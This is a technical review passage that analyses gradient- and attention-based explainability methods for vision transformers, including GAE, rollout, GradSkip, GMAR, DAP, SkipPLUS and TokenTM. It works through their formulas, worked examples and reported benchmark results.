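Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, changed what goes into the product. They first choose an output y to explain, such as the logit for "dog", and calculate its gradient with respect to every attention weight. Each layer's map becomes

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\bigl[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\bigr], \qquad \nabla A = \frac{\partial y}{\partial A}$$

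where ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, the plus sign replaces negative results with zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the heads. The contribution map R starts as the identity, and each layer in turn updates it:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

This is the same as multiplying R by (I + Ā). The final scores are again the class token's row.

The gradient supplies much of the information that rollout lacks. A head's output is a weighted sum of transformed tokens, so the gradient of the logit with respect to one attention weight measures how far that token's transformed vector pushes the logit up or down. In the first section's table, these gradients are 0.1, 2 and −1 for tokens A, B and C. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient gives 0.07, 0.40 and −0.10, which are exactly the effects on the logit listed in the table. GAE therefore accounts for the values, the chosen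 class and how later layers use the head's output.

In a full transformer the match is only approximate, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and the softmax, normalisation and MLP layers respond nonlinearly to larger ones. Cui and Fan point out that treating attention times gradient as a share of the output assumes that the network is linear and has no constant term. Their small model satisfies both conditions. If the residual connections are also weighted by their gradients, the entries for each layer add up to the model's output of 0.0955.

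Clipping then discards the evidence against the prediction. Token C's −0.10 becomes zero, so C looks irrelevant even though it lowered the logit. Because GAE clips before averaging the heads, it can also give a positive score to a token that lowers the output overall. If a token has a product of +0.20 in one head and −0.30 in another, the signed average is −0.05, but GAE replaces the −0.30 with zero and gets +0.10.

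Clipping still has experimental support. In *Grad-SAM*, Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021) tested it on BERT classifiers. They scored each token by summing attention times gradient over all heads, layers and receiving tokens, then masked all but the highest-scoring 20% of tokens, or 30% for film reviews. With clipping, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.921 on news topics and 0.949 on film reviews, compared with 0.778 and 0.743 without it. They explain that many attention weights are close to zero but have negative gradients, and that together these small terms can cancel the few large positive ones.

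*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* suggests that later methods kept the clipping partly because GAE had inherited it from Chefer and colleagues' previous method, and partly because signed and absolute gradients gave poor heatmaps. In Barkan and colleagues' tests, clipping helps find the tokens that supported a prediction, but it makes it impossible to show which tokens opposed the prediction.

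GAE outperformed rollout in its original tests, though by widely varying amounts. Chefer and colleagues removed pixels from ImageNet images in order of importance and measured the area under the base Vision Transformer's accuracy curve. When they removed the most important pixels first, where lower is better, rollout scored 20.05 and GAE scored 17.32. When they removed the least important first, where higher is better, rollout scored 53.10 and GAE scored 54.61. Explaining the correct class instead of the predicted one improved GAE's scores slightly, to 16.72 and 55.67.

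The gap was far larger on DETR, an object detector whose object queries draw on image tokens through a separate attention step called co-attention. Chefer and colleagues turned each heatmap into an object mask and counted the mask as correct if its overlap (IoU) with the true object was at least 0.2, a looser threshold than the usual 0.5. GAE had an average precision of 13.1, and rollout had 0.1. Rollout has no rule for co-attention, so Chefer and colleagues had to extend it. The last layer's raw attention scored 5.6, which suggests that rollout's near-zero score was due at least partly to the extension.

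*Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* (2023) attributes GAE's advantage over rollout to gradient weighting and notes that both methods add the residual path with a fixed weight.

GAE is still in use, including in models much larger than those it was first tested on. Lei, Gu and colleagues used it in *Task-Related Token Compression in Multi-Modal Large Language Models from an Explainability Perspective* (2025) to decide which image tokens a language model could do without. They calculated scores for each generated word from the last token's row and averaged them over the answer. Keeping the top half of the image tokens preserved more than 98% of performance on image benchmarks and 99% on video benchmarks. GAE's ranking is good enough to separate useful tokens from dispensable ones, but the result doesn't show whether multiplying the maps helped.

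### What remains of the multiplication

Cui and Fan addressed that question by expanding the product. For three layers,

$$(I+\bar{A}_3)(I+\bar{A}_2)(I+\bar{A}_1) = I + (\bar{A}_1+\bar{A}_2+\bar{A}_3) + (\bar{A}_2\bar{A}_1+\bar{A}_3\bar{A}_1+\bar{A}_3\bar{A}_2) + \bar{A}_3\bar{A}_2\bar{A}_1$$

The identity affects only the class token's score for itself, which GAE drops. The rest is the sum of the weighted maps (the first-order terms) plus products of two or more maps. If the entries of the weighted maps are small, the products are even smaller.

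The three-token model makes the difference visible. All of its gradients are positive or zero, so clipping has no effect. Cui and Fan first used the patches given above and then multiplied both by 10,000 while keeping the attention maps fixed. The class token's row came out as follows, with the exact contributions and the rollout scores added for comparison:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 2's share |
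|---|---|---|---|
| Exact contribution | 0.0439 | 0.0516 | 54% |
| Rollout | 0.183 | 0.161 | 47% |
| Original input: first-order terms | 0.04725 | 0.04958 | 51% |
| Original input: products | 0.00101 | 0.00131 | 56% |
| Original input: GAE score | 0.04826 | 0.05089 | 51% |
| Input × 10,000: first-order terms | 472.5 | 495.8 | 51% |
| Input × 10,000: products | 4.79 million | 8.58 million | 64% |
| Input × 10,000: GAE score | 4.79 million | 8.58 million | 64% |

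With the original input, the products add 2% to 3% to the first-order terms, so GAE is nearly a plain sum over layers. The products determine the result with the larger input, where they are more than 10,000 times the first-order terms. The rescaling does not change how the model divides its attention. Both exact contributions are 10,000 times larger, so patch 2's true share is still 54%, but its share of the GAE scores rises from 51% to 64%.

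The larger input is artificial, since a real transformer's attention maps would change with its input and normalisation would limit the effect. Cui and Fan therefore measured the weighted maps of the base Vision Transformer on 5,000 ImageNet images. The roughly 2.3 billion values had a mean of 0.0000212 and a standard deviation of 0.00027. Only about 0.2% were 0.001 or more, and four reached 1.

These values are small enough that the products are usually minor. A 12-layer model has 12 first-order terms and 66 products of two maps, and each entry of a product sums over 197 tokens. If every value equalled the mean, the 66 products together would add about 2% to the first-order terms. This is only a rough estimate, because real values are uneven and the class token's row may contain many of the large ones.

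A perturbation test gives more direct evidence. Cui and Fan removed tokens in the order given by GAE and then in the order given by a plain sum of the weighted maps, and the two perturbation curves were nearly identical. The curves depend only on the token ranking and come from one architecture, but they are good evidence that the multiplication can be left out for that model.

If so, GAE doesn't solve the problem that rollout was meant to solve. A first-order term credits patch 1 with everything the class token takes from position 1, even in the last layer, when that position also contains material from other patches. In the three-token model, the class token takes 0.0219 from position 1 in the third layer, and about a quarter of that originally came from patch 2. Only the products of maps from different layers could trace that quarter back to patch 2. Rollout follows this mixing, but its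 rows become more similar as depth increases. GAE's rows stay distinct because it hardly follows the mixing.

A plain sum also resembles existing methods. Barkan and colleagues' Grad-SAM adds up the same weighted maps without multiplying them, although it counts the attention a token receives from all tokens, not just the class token. *DEX-AR* (2026), a method for explaining vision-language models, uses another sum over layers as a baseline. This baseline adds up the heads before clipping, so positive and negative effects can cancel within a layer.

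The result doesn't automatically extend to models with co-attention. Cui and Fan found a mean weighted value of 0.00018 for LXMERT, which answers questions about images, and 0.000003 for DETR. DETR also had 1,025 values of 1 or more, so products could matter on some of its images. More importantly, Chefer and colleagues noticed that gradient weighting makes the accumulated self-attention scores small. Their rule for co-attention rescales each row of those scores to sum to 1 before multiplying, so small raw values no longer make the products negligible.

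Chefer and colleagues' ablations support this distinction. On DETR, leaving out the rescaling reduced average precision from 13.1 to 11.7, and removing the self-attention factors from the co-attention rule reduced it to 11.5. Multiplying by these factors therefore helped, although the version without them still beat every earlier method in the comparison. Keeping only the newly multiplied term at each step and dropping the accumulated scores reduced precision to 0.1. This fits the view that the sum accounts for most of the method's performance, but the change also removes the residual connection, so either could explain the drop.

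### The argument from units

Cui and Fan go further and argue that the products are invalid whatever their size. If a model predicts a length in metres, each entry of a weighted map is a contribution in metres, a product of two maps is in square metres, and a product of three is in cubic metres. GAE adds these together, so Cui and Fan conclude that the total has no physical meaning.

Part of this argument is algebra and doesn't depend on how one interprets attention. Measuring the same length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the output and the first-order terms by 100, the products of two maps by 10,000 and the products of three by a million. The relative scores of the patches can therefore change with the unit even though the model and its evidence are the same, which is a defect in a method meant to divide up credit.

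The stronger claim, that weighted maps must not be multiplied at all, depends on interpreting each entry as a literal share of the output. One could instead treat the gradient as a measure of importance and rescale every weighted map before multiplying, which would remove the units. Chefer and colleagues' rescaling for co-attention does this for part of their rule. Experiments would be needed to show whether such a product is a better explanation, because the measurements on the base Vision Transformer cover only unscaled maps.

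Cui and Fan's alternative, Cumulative Asset Holdings, avoids multiplication by calculating each patch's Integrated Gradients score at the input of every attention block and adding up the scores. The name comes from an analogy with people who redistribute a fixed sum of money at a series of meetings. Like GAE's first-order terms, however, the method credits everything at a position to the patch that started there. Cui and Fan show example heatmaps but don't compare the method with GAE on localisation or perturbation tests, which they consider flawed. They judge it only by how closely the Integrated Gradients scores add up to the output.

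## Weighting the attention heads and the residual path

Rollout simplifies each layer by assuming that all attention heads count equally and that the residual connection counts as exactly one identity matrix. Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads only to keep the analysis simple, and their halving step fixes the residual share at one half for every layer, token and image. Several later methods replace one or both assumptions with values taken from the model, and GradSkip (July 2026) replaces both.

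### How the assumptions change a ranking

Suppose a layer has two heads. The class token gives patches A and B attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in the first head, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the second. The plain average is 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B. If the second head hardly affects the prediction and we weight the heads 0.9 and 0.1 instead of equally, the average becomes 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, so A now ranks above B.

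The residual share can do the same over several layers. Suppose that in every layer the class token attends only to A, A attends only to B, and B attends only to itself. A has a direct path to the class token, while material from B must first pass through A. If r is the residual share and L the number of layers, the class token's row of the rollout is

$$R_A = L\,r^{L-1}(1-r), \qquad R_B = 1 - r^L - R_A$$

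The formula for A counts the routes with exactly one attention step, which can occur in any of the L layers. The remaining $r^L$ stays with the class token.

| Residual share | A, 3 layers | B, 3 layers | A, 12 layers | B, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.003 | 0.997 |
| 0.8 | 0.384 | 0.104 | 0.206 | 0.725 |
| 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.028 | 0.377 | 0.341 |

With three layers, B ranks first at rollout's share of 0.5, but A ranks first once the share exceeds about 0.56. With twelve layers, A ranks first only when the share exceeds about 0.89. The attention maps are identical throughout, so the ranking depends on the share, which is an assumption of rollout.

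Like Rollout, GAE adds an identity matrix, but it weights the attention maps by their gradients, which makes their entries very small. At the mean value measured on the base Vision Transformer, a row of 197 entries adds up to about 0.004, so the implied residual share is above 99%. Rollout and GAE therefore assume very different residual shares.

### GradSkip

*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* introduces GradSkip, which starts at the last layer and passes relevance backward from patch to patch. Let $O^l$ be the tokens leaving block l and $G^l$ the gradient of the class score with respect to them. GradSkip first rescales each layer's gradients to the same overall size:

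$$\tilde{G}^l = \frac{\mu}{\lVert G^l\rVert}\,G^l$$

Here μ is the average gradient size across layers. The aim is to correct imbalances in how gradients flow through transformers. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) addresses the same problem by changing the backward pass itself.

Each patch's starting relevance is the sum of |gradient × activation| over its vector, scaled so that the values for all patches add up to 1. Relevance is therefore always positive, so GradSkip cannot show which patches counted against the prediction.

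Each head q then gets two scores. The gradient score is high if the head attends to tokens with large gradients:

$$g_q = \sum_{i,j} A_{q,ij}\,\lVert \tilde{G}_j\rVert$$

GradSkip sets a head's score to zero if it is below a fraction γ of the layer's highest score, then scales the remaining scores to sum to 1. Unlike GAE, it does not take its gradients with respect to the attention weights. The score shows whether a head attends to important positions, but not whether the prediction would change if the head changed.

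The other score is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality better known from income statistics. For N attention values sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$\mathrm{Gini} = \frac{2\sum_u u\,a_u}{N\sum_u a_u} - \frac{N+1}{N}$$

Four equal weights give 0, weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 give 0.45, and a single non-zero weight gives 0.75, the maximum for four values. A high coefficient means that the head concentrates on few tokens, whatever class is being explained. After scaling the coefficients to sum to 1, GradSkip mixes the two scores into a head weight:

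$$\omega_q = \alpha\,\tilde{g}_q + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{s}_q$$

where $\tilde{g}_q$ and $\tilde{s}_q$ are the scaled gradient and Gini scores. The reported settings are α = 0.5 and γ = 0.25.

The weighted heads form one matrix per layer, which GradSkip also multiplies by token lengths and gradient sizes:

$$W_{ij} = \Bigl(\sum_q \omega_q A_{q,ij}\Bigr)\lVert \tilde{G}_i\rVert\,\lVert O_j\rVert$$

It then scales each row of W to sum to 1. Finally, it splits the relevance between a main path and a skip path:

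$$\beta = \frac{\sum |\tilde{G}^l O^l|}{\sum |\tilde{G}^l O^l| + \sum |\tilde{G}^l O^{l-1}|}, \qquad R^{l-1} = \beta\,W^{\top}R^l + (1-\beta)\,R^l$$

The products in β are entry by entry, and the sums run over all patches and vector components.

GradSkip's correction for gradient imbalance leaves the heatmap unchanged, apart from the negligible effect of the constant that prevents division by zero. The rescaling factor is the same for every token and head in a layer, so it cancels from the starting relevance, the head weights, the rows of W, and β. The gradient size of token i also cancels, because it multiplies all of row i.

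A more serious problem is that the split, though it depends on the image, doesn't measure how much the block contributed. The paper says that a block acting mostly as an identity should send most of its relevance through the skip path. But $O^l$ is the block's output, which already includes its input, so if the block changes nothing, the two sums are equal and β is one half, as in rollout. For a single number with a gradient of 1 and an input of 10, a block that adds 1 has a β of 11/21, or 0.52, although it supplied only an eleventh of the output. A block that subtracts 9 has a β of 1/11, or 0.09, although it removed most of the input.

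GradSkip does not separate the MLP from attention within a block, and it distributes the whole main-path share using the attention map. If the MLP greatly changes one patch's token, β can rise, which moves more of that patch's relevance to the tokens it attended to, even though the MLP moves no information between tokens.

GradSkip also leaves out the class token, and the paper acknowledges that this may discard useful information. Leaving it out makes the starting formula undefined on a standard Vision Transformer, because the classifier reads only the class token after the last block, so the patch tokens leaving that block have zero gradients. The tests on such models presumably started from an earlier point, which the formulas don't specify.

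### GradSkip's results

The GradSkip paper tests the method on 5,000 ImageNet images and on BloodMNIST, a medical image dataset, using the base Vision Transformer and DeiT, a variant designed to train on less data. Its main faithfulness score is insertion AUC minus deletion AUC. The closest competitor is MUTEX, which treats the attention maps as a network of connected layers and uses that network to generate masks. TIS also masks parts of the input repeatedly, while Finer-CAM refines Grad-CAM. The table gives the ImageNet results on the base Vision Transformer, listing scores for replacing removed pixels with the mean, black and random values, in that order. Compute is in GFLOPs, or billions of arithmetic operations, per heatmap.

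| Method | Insertion − deletion (higher is better) | Violation ratio (lower is better) | Pointing Game | GFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45, 0.44, 0.45 | 0.11, 0.12, 0.14 | 0.868 | 69 |
| MUTEX | 0.43, 0.43, 0.40 | 0.14, 0.15, 0.14 | 0.861 | 1,003 |
| TIS | 0.42, 0.40, 0.38 | 0.16, 0.18, 0.15 | 0.823 | 17,809 |
| Finer-CAM | 0.37, 0.37, 0.31 | 0.18, 0.19, 0.13 | 0.805 | 85 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29, 0.26, 0.30 | 0.23, 0.27, 0.20 | 0.484 | 67 |

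GradSkip's clearest advantage is that it needs little computation. It uses one forward and one backward pass, about a fourteenth of MUTEX's computation, and still matches or slightly exceeds MUTEX's faithfulness. On BloodMNIST, its insertion score minus its deletion score is 0 to 0.03 higher than MUTEX's.

Finer-CAM has fewer sign violations than GradSkip on ImageNet with random replacement, and MUTEX scores higher than GradSkip in the Pointing Game on DeiT, 0.837 to 0.831. The three LRP methods in the comparison also use slightly less compute. More importantly, the comparison omits rollout and GAE, the methods whose assumptions GradSkip replaces, so it doesn't measure how much GradSkip improves on them.

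The largest reported gain is on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes in which objects and surfaces are outlined and sorted into 150 categories. With SegFormer, a transformer that labels every pixel, GradSkip has a mean IoU of 0.371, compared with 0.241 for MUTEX and 0.104 for Finer-CAM. Pixel accuracy is much closer, at 0.815 for GradSkip and 0.803 for Finer-CAM. GradSkip uses 28.5 GFLOPs, compared with 472 for MUTEX.

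The size of the IoU gain depends on a threshold that the paper describes in two ways. The setup keeps the 75% most relevant pixels, whereas the example images show pixels with a score above 0.75. The first rule would give every method's mask the same area, so it couldn't produce the overextended Finer-CAM masks to which the paper attributes the low IoU. The second rule could produce them, but it makes the result depend on how each method scales its scores. Average precision would be a safer comparison because it needs no threshold.

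### Head weights, class priors and skipped layers

Jo, Jang and Park (2025), in *GMAR*, changed only the head weights and the strength of the residual term. They calculate the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the attention maps, then weight each head by the total size of its gradients. The L1 version adds up absolute values, and the L2 version takes the square root of the summed squares. The weighted maps then enter the rollout through

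$$R \leftarrow R A_w + \alpha I$$

where $A_w$ is the layer's weighted map and α, unrelated to GradSkip's α, sets the residual strength. This is not the usual residual correction, which adds the identity to each layer's map before multiplying. After two layers the formula gives $A_1A_2 + \alpha A_2 + \alpha I$, with no term for $A_1$ alone. A patch that reaches the class token in the first layer and stays there through the residual connection gets no credit for that route.

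On a large Vision Transformer fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small images, the L2 version reduced the deletion score from rollout's 12.17 to 10.64. The insertion score improved only from 11.97 to 12.16. Grad-CAM still had the best deletion score, 10.09.

The same three researchers later retested GMAR in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (April 2026), and the gain disappeared. On ImageNet images with a large Vision Transformer, GMAR scored 0.565 on deletion and 0.686 on insertion, compared with 0.564 and 0.694 for rollout. GMAR's head weights depend on the class, but its maps for the predicted class and the runner-up ranked the patches almost identically.

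Decision-Aware Attention Propagation (DAP) keeps the averaged heads and the identity matrix, and brings in the class through the patches instead. It calculates a Grad-CAM map, scales it to run from 0 to 1, and uses it as a prior d, with the class token fixed at 1. Each layer's matrix becomes

$$\hat{T}_{ij} = (A + I)_{ij}\,d_i\,d_j$$

and DAP then scales its rows to sum to 1. As the paper notes, $d_i$ cancels in this last step, so only the prior of the token supplying the information matters. The scaling also changes the residual share, even though the identity matrix stays in place. If the class token attends only to patches and their attention-weighted average prior is 0.25, its residual share rises from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8.

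DAP does much better than rollout on the base Vision Transformer. When the model is given only the top 10% of patches, it keeps 63% of its original confidence with DAP and 27% with rollout. But most of this improvement comes from Grad-CAM, which reaches 57% by itself. DAP's insertion score is only slightly higher than Grad-CAM's (0.755 against 0.748), and their deletion scores are nearly equal. On the smallest model tested, DAP did worse than rollout on all three measures.

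An ablation also showed little benefit from applying the prior in every layer. Multiplying a finished rollout map by the prior once preserved 62.9% of the confidence, compared with 63.3% for the full method. Class sensitivity, which is higher when the maps for two classes differ more, was 0.252 with the single multiplication and 0.259 with the full method. Applying the prior in every layer did make the maps more compact, with 36% of the relevance in the top tenth of patches instead of 28%.

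Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, changed how layers combine. Their PLUS method runs an attribution method from every layer to the output, treating the tokens at that layer as the input, and adds up the maps. SkipPLUS starts halfway through the network:

$$S = \sum_{l=\lceil L/2\rceil}^{L-1} \mathcal{A}(f_l)(x_l)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the chosen attribution method, $x_l$ the tokens entering layer $l$, and $f_l$ the rest of the network. Layers are numbered from 0, so a 12-layer model uses its last six.

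Mehri and colleagues did this because attribution that began in the first layers was noisy, and because multiplying small or clipped values can bring the result close to zero. One rollout-based method produced nearly all-zero maps on the base Vision Transformer and scored worse than random. They got their best results by applying SkipPLUS to DecompX, which splits each token's vector into parts from each input token. The combination beat plain DecompX and every other method in most tests. The exception was insertion on one large model, where another method did best and the combination remained competitive. They present the results as charts without exact values, so the size of the gain is unclear.

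The same changes had little effect on GAE's results, which fits the finding that its products hardly matter. SkipPLUS shares a weakness with GAE, since neither accounts for how earlier layers have already mixed the patches.

### What the ablations separate

GradSkip's ablation is the best evidence for weighting heads. With mean replacement on ImageNet, its insertion-minus-deletion score is 0.45 at the chosen settings. The score falls to 0.35 with gradient scores alone, 0.33 with Gini scores alone, and 0.37 with both scores but no threshold γ.

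The test doesn't include equal head weights, but the Gini-only version may come close, since a head with a coefficient of 0.9 gets only 1.5 times the weight of a head with 0.6. In a separate test, using only the most concentrated quarter of heads improved the score by 0.264 on average over using all heads, while using only the least concentrated quarter reduced it by 0.091. Both results support treating heads unequally, although the improvement varied widely between cases (reported spread ±0.210).

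The gains are sensitive to tuning. Every other value of α or γ in the ablation scores below MUTEX with mean and black replacement. The best row also matches the main ImageNet results exactly, which suggests the settings were chosen on the test images. The DeiT and BloodMNIST results are better evidence because they use the same settings on a different model or dataset.

No experiment isolates the effect of GradSkip's skip split. The ablation varies only α and γ, and never compares the calculated β with a fixed value of one half. GMAR's comparison with rollout changes both the head weights and the residual formula, so even its original gain cannot be attributed to either change alone.

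In *FocusViT*, Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026) use head weights like GMAR's, skip the layers before a starting layer chosen for faithfulness on validation images, and add the later maps together. Their method has a higher Faithfulness Correlation than rollout on all five datasets tested, for example 0.035 against 0.022 on flowers. But they don't test the head weights and the skipped layers separately, or compare the method with SkipPLUS, so the source of the improvement is also unknown.

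## Adding token transformations to the attention map

Head weights and residual shares set how strongly each attention map counts, but they don't describe how a layer changes the tokens. TokenTM, which Wu and colleagues introduce in *Token Transformation Matters*, adds this information to GAE. It weights each attended token by how the attention layer transforms it and gives every MLP layer its own matrix. The token weights can change how the patches rank, but the MLP matrices, as published, are so close to the identity on a standard Vision Transformer that they can hardly affect the heatmap.

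### One form for both kinds of layer

Wu and colleagues count attention and the MLP as separate layers, so a Vision Transformer with 12 blocks has 24 of them. Let the rows of E be the n tokens entering a layer. In an attention head, the value and output matrices combine into one matrix, and multiplying E by it gives the transformed tokens Ẽ. The layer's output is then

$$\mathrm{Attention}(E) = E + \sum_h A_h\,\widetilde{E}_h$$

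where h runs over the heads. For the MLP layer, Ẽ is the set of vectors that the MLP adds to the tokens, and the output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(E) = E + I\,\widetilde{E}$$

In both layers, each token's output is therefore its original vector plus a weighted sum of transformed vectors. The MLP is the special case with one head and the identity matrix I as its attention map.

Rollout and GAE represent the first term with an identity matrix and the second with attention weights. Wu and colleagues object that this leaves out the vectors being weighted.

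These formulas leave out normalisation and the learned constants. A real Vision Transformer normalises each token before transforming it, so doubling a token's length leaves Ẽ unchanged and halves the ratio of Ẽ's length to the token's. Under the formula as written, Ẽ would also double and the ratio would stay the same. The paper doesn't specify which version its experiments used.

### Length, direction and the update matrices

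The method measures length first. It divides the length of each transformed token by the length of its original, which makes the original token the unit of comparison. Each column j of the attention map then gets the factor

$$\frac{\lVert \widetilde{E}_j\rVert}{\lVert E_j\rVert}$$

A ratio of 2 means that the layer has doubled the length of token j's vector. The factor applies to column j because that column describes what token j contributes to the other tokens.

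The second measurement is the cosine of the angle between a token and its transformed version, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Negative factors would flip the signs of contributions as the layers accumulate, so Wu and colleagues put the cosines through a softmax across all tokens. They call the result the normalised exponential cosine correlation (NECC):

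$$\mathrm{NECC}_j = \frac{\exp\bigl(\cos(E_j,\widetilde{E}_j)\bigr)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp\bigl(\cos(E_k,\widetilde{E}_k)\bigr)}$$

The two measurements multiply to give a transformation weight for each token, and the diagonal matrix W holds these weights:

$$W_{jj} = \frac{\lVert \widetilde{E}_j\rVert}{\lVert E_j\rVert}\,\mathrm{NECC}_j$$

Each layer then gets an update matrix U. For attention and for the MLP, these are

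$$U_{\text{att}} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\bigl[(\nabla A)^+ \odot (AW)\bigr], \qquad U_{\text{MLP}} = I + W$$

The attention update is GAE's update with W inserted. Each head has its own A and W, and ∇A is the gradient of the probability of the class being explained with respect to the attention weights. The MLP update contains no gradient.

The contribution map starts as a diagonal matrix of input-token lengths, and every layer multiplies it from the left:

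$$C = U_{24}\cdots U_2\,U_1\,\mathrm{diag}\bigl(\lVert E^0_1\rVert,\dots,\lVert E^0_n\rVert\bigr)$$

for a 12-block model. As in GAE, the class token's row gives the heatmap. Starting from lengths makes sense because the layer weights are only ratios. In the first attention layer, the starting length of token j cancels the denominator of its ratio and leaves the length of the transformed vector. Later layers have different denominators, so the cancellation is no longer exact, and a patch with a long input vector can keep an advantage through the whole product.

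Wu and colleagues justify NECC by arguing that a transformed token correlates more strongly with its original when their directions are similar. This is true of the vectors, but cosine similarity is a poor measure of how much of the token's information survives. A matrix that rotates every vector by 90 degrees loses no information, since the rotation can be reversed, yet every cosine is 0. NECC treats tokens equally when they all have the same cosine. Otherwise, it favours the tokens whose direction changed least, by a factor of up to e², or about 7.4.

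### A worked example

In this example, one attention head processes three tokens: the class token (1, 0), patch a (2, 0) and patch b (0, 1). The combined value and output matrix has rows (0.2, 0) and (0.9, 1.2). It transforms a token by multiplying the token's first number by the first row and its second number by the second row, then adding the results. The class token attends to itself, a and b with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The logit is the final class token's first number minus its second, so the read-out vector is (1, −1).

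| Token | Attention | Transformed vector | Length ratio | Contribution length | Cosine | NECC | Effect on logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.355 | +0.04 |
| a | 0.5 | (0.4, 0) | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.355 | +0.20 |
| b | 0.3 | (0.9, 1.2) | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.290 | −0.09 |

Attention ranks a ahead of b, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The contribution length is the attention weight times the length of the transformed vector. It reverses the order, with 0.20 for a and 0.45 for b. TokenTM gets the same scores by multiplying the attention weight, the ratio and the starting length, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.20 for a and 0.3 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.45 for b. NECC reduces the scores to 0.071 for a and 0.131 for b, which keeps b ahead.

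Length does not show whether b raises or lowers the logit. Patch b adds 0.27 to the first number of the class token and 0.36 to the second, so it lowers the logit by 0.09. The logit's gradient with respect to b's attention weight is also negative (0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3). Clipping turns it into zero, so b's final score is zero. For a, the gradient is 0.4 and the final score is 0.028. (The example uses the gradient of the logit instead of the probability to keep the numbers simple.) TokenTM thus ranks a first, as attention did, but its scores don't show that b lowered the logit.

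### Counting the length twice

GAE's gradient already accounts for the transformed vector, including its length, so attention times gradient gives the exact effects in the table, +0.20 and −0.09. TokenTM multiplies by the length again.

The consequence is easier to see if both patches support the prediction. Change the read-out vector to (1, 0), so that the logit is just the first number. The gradients are then 0.4 for a and 0.9 for b, and the scores become:

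| | a | b | b's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Exact effect on logit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 57% |
| GAE | 0.20 | 0.27 | 57% |
| TokenTM without NECC | 0.080 | 0.405 | 84% |
| TokenTM | 0.028 | 0.118 | 81% |

GAE matches the exact effects here, but TokenTM overstates b's lead. If the layer made b's transformed vector twice as long, b's effect on the logit would double, but its TokenTM score would quadruple.

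This weakens the main argument for the method, which is that attention-based explanations overlook the transformed tokens. That criticism applies to raw attention and rollout, but much less to GAE. Kobayashi and colleagues had a stronger reason to multiply attention by vector length in BERT, because they used no gradient.

TokenTM could still produce better heatmaps than GAE in a full network, where the gradient is only an approximation and giving extra weight to long vectors might happen to suppress background noise. But then the justification has to come from the tests, because the layer's decomposition doesn't provide one.

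### What the MLP update can do

The MLP update is diagonal, so it multiplies each token's row of the contribution map by one number and moves nothing between rows. Write that number for token i in block k as

$$m_i^{(k)} = 1 + W_{ii}^{(k)}$$

and let $B^{(k)}$ be the gradient-weighted attention term in the same block. The block changes the map by

$$C \leftarrow M^{(k)}\bigl(I + B^{(k)}\bigr)\,C$$

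where $M^{(k)}$ has the factors m on its diagonal.

If every B were zero, the class token's row would contain nothing but its own entry, whatever the MLP layers did. The MLP factors can reach the patch scores only by multiplying attention terms. Keeping the routes with a single attention step, which dominate GAE on the base Vision Transformer, the score of patch j for class token c is

$$C_{cj} \approx \lVert E_j^0\rVert \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Bigl(\prod_{k\ge l} m_c^{(k)}\Bigr)\,B_{cj}^{(l)}\,\Bigl(\prod_{k<l} m_j^{(k)}\Bigr)$$

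with L the number of blocks. Each attention term picks up the patch's own MLP factors from the blocks before it, and the class token's factors from its own block onward. The patch's factors can raise one patch above another. The class token's factors are the same for all patches, so they only change how much each block counts. In the last block, the MLP multiplies the class token's whole row by a single number and leaves the relative scores as they were.

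The update also does not depend on the class being explained. A patch gets the same MLP factors in the heatmaps for "dog" and "cat", and only B differs.

Another limitation is that m is always greater than 1. Suppose a patch token enters the MLP as (2, 0) and the MLP adds (−2, 0), leaving the zero vector. The length ratio is 1 and the cosine is −1, so NECC is small but positive, and the update slightly raises the erased token's row. A method that multiplies the row by the token's length after the MLP divided by its length before would set the row to zero.

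The size of the update depends mostly on NECC. The NECC values of all n tokens add up to 1, so their average is 1/n, or 0.0051 for a 224-pixel image with 197 tokens. If the MLP adds a vector as long as the token itself, a length ratio of 1, the factor is about 1.005. Over twelve such layers, the factors multiply to about 1.06. The patches differ by less than this 6%, because a factor that they all share has no effect on the heatmap.

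TokenTM's explicit MLP term captures little of the MLP's effect in the first section's example. The MLP changed token B from (0, 2) to (2, 0), which raised B's contribution to the logit from 0 to 0.40. The vector it added, (2, −2), is 1.41 times as long as the original and has a cosine of −0.71 with it. If B were one of 197 tokens and the others had cosines of 0, its MLP factor would be 1.0035, an increase of about a third of a percent. The gradient on B's next attention weight would rise from 0 to 2, because the next attention layer takes the changed token as input. GAE therefore captures this MLP effect through the gradient.

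NECC also makes the update depend on the number of tokens, although the MLP processes each token separately. A 384-pixel image has 577 tokens with the same patch size, which lowers the factor for a ratio of 1 from 1.005 to 1.0017 even though the MLP's effect on a given token hasn't changed.

The shrinkage matters less in the attention layers because NECC reduces the whole term B by roughly the same factor. That factor cancels when patches are compared, leaving the differences in length ratio and cosine. NECC shrinks products of two attention terms further. In GAE, these products added an estimated 2% to the first-order terms on the base Vision Transformer. At length ratios near 1, an additional factor of 1/197 reduces that to about 0.01%, so TokenTM is even closer to a weighted sum over layers than GAE is.

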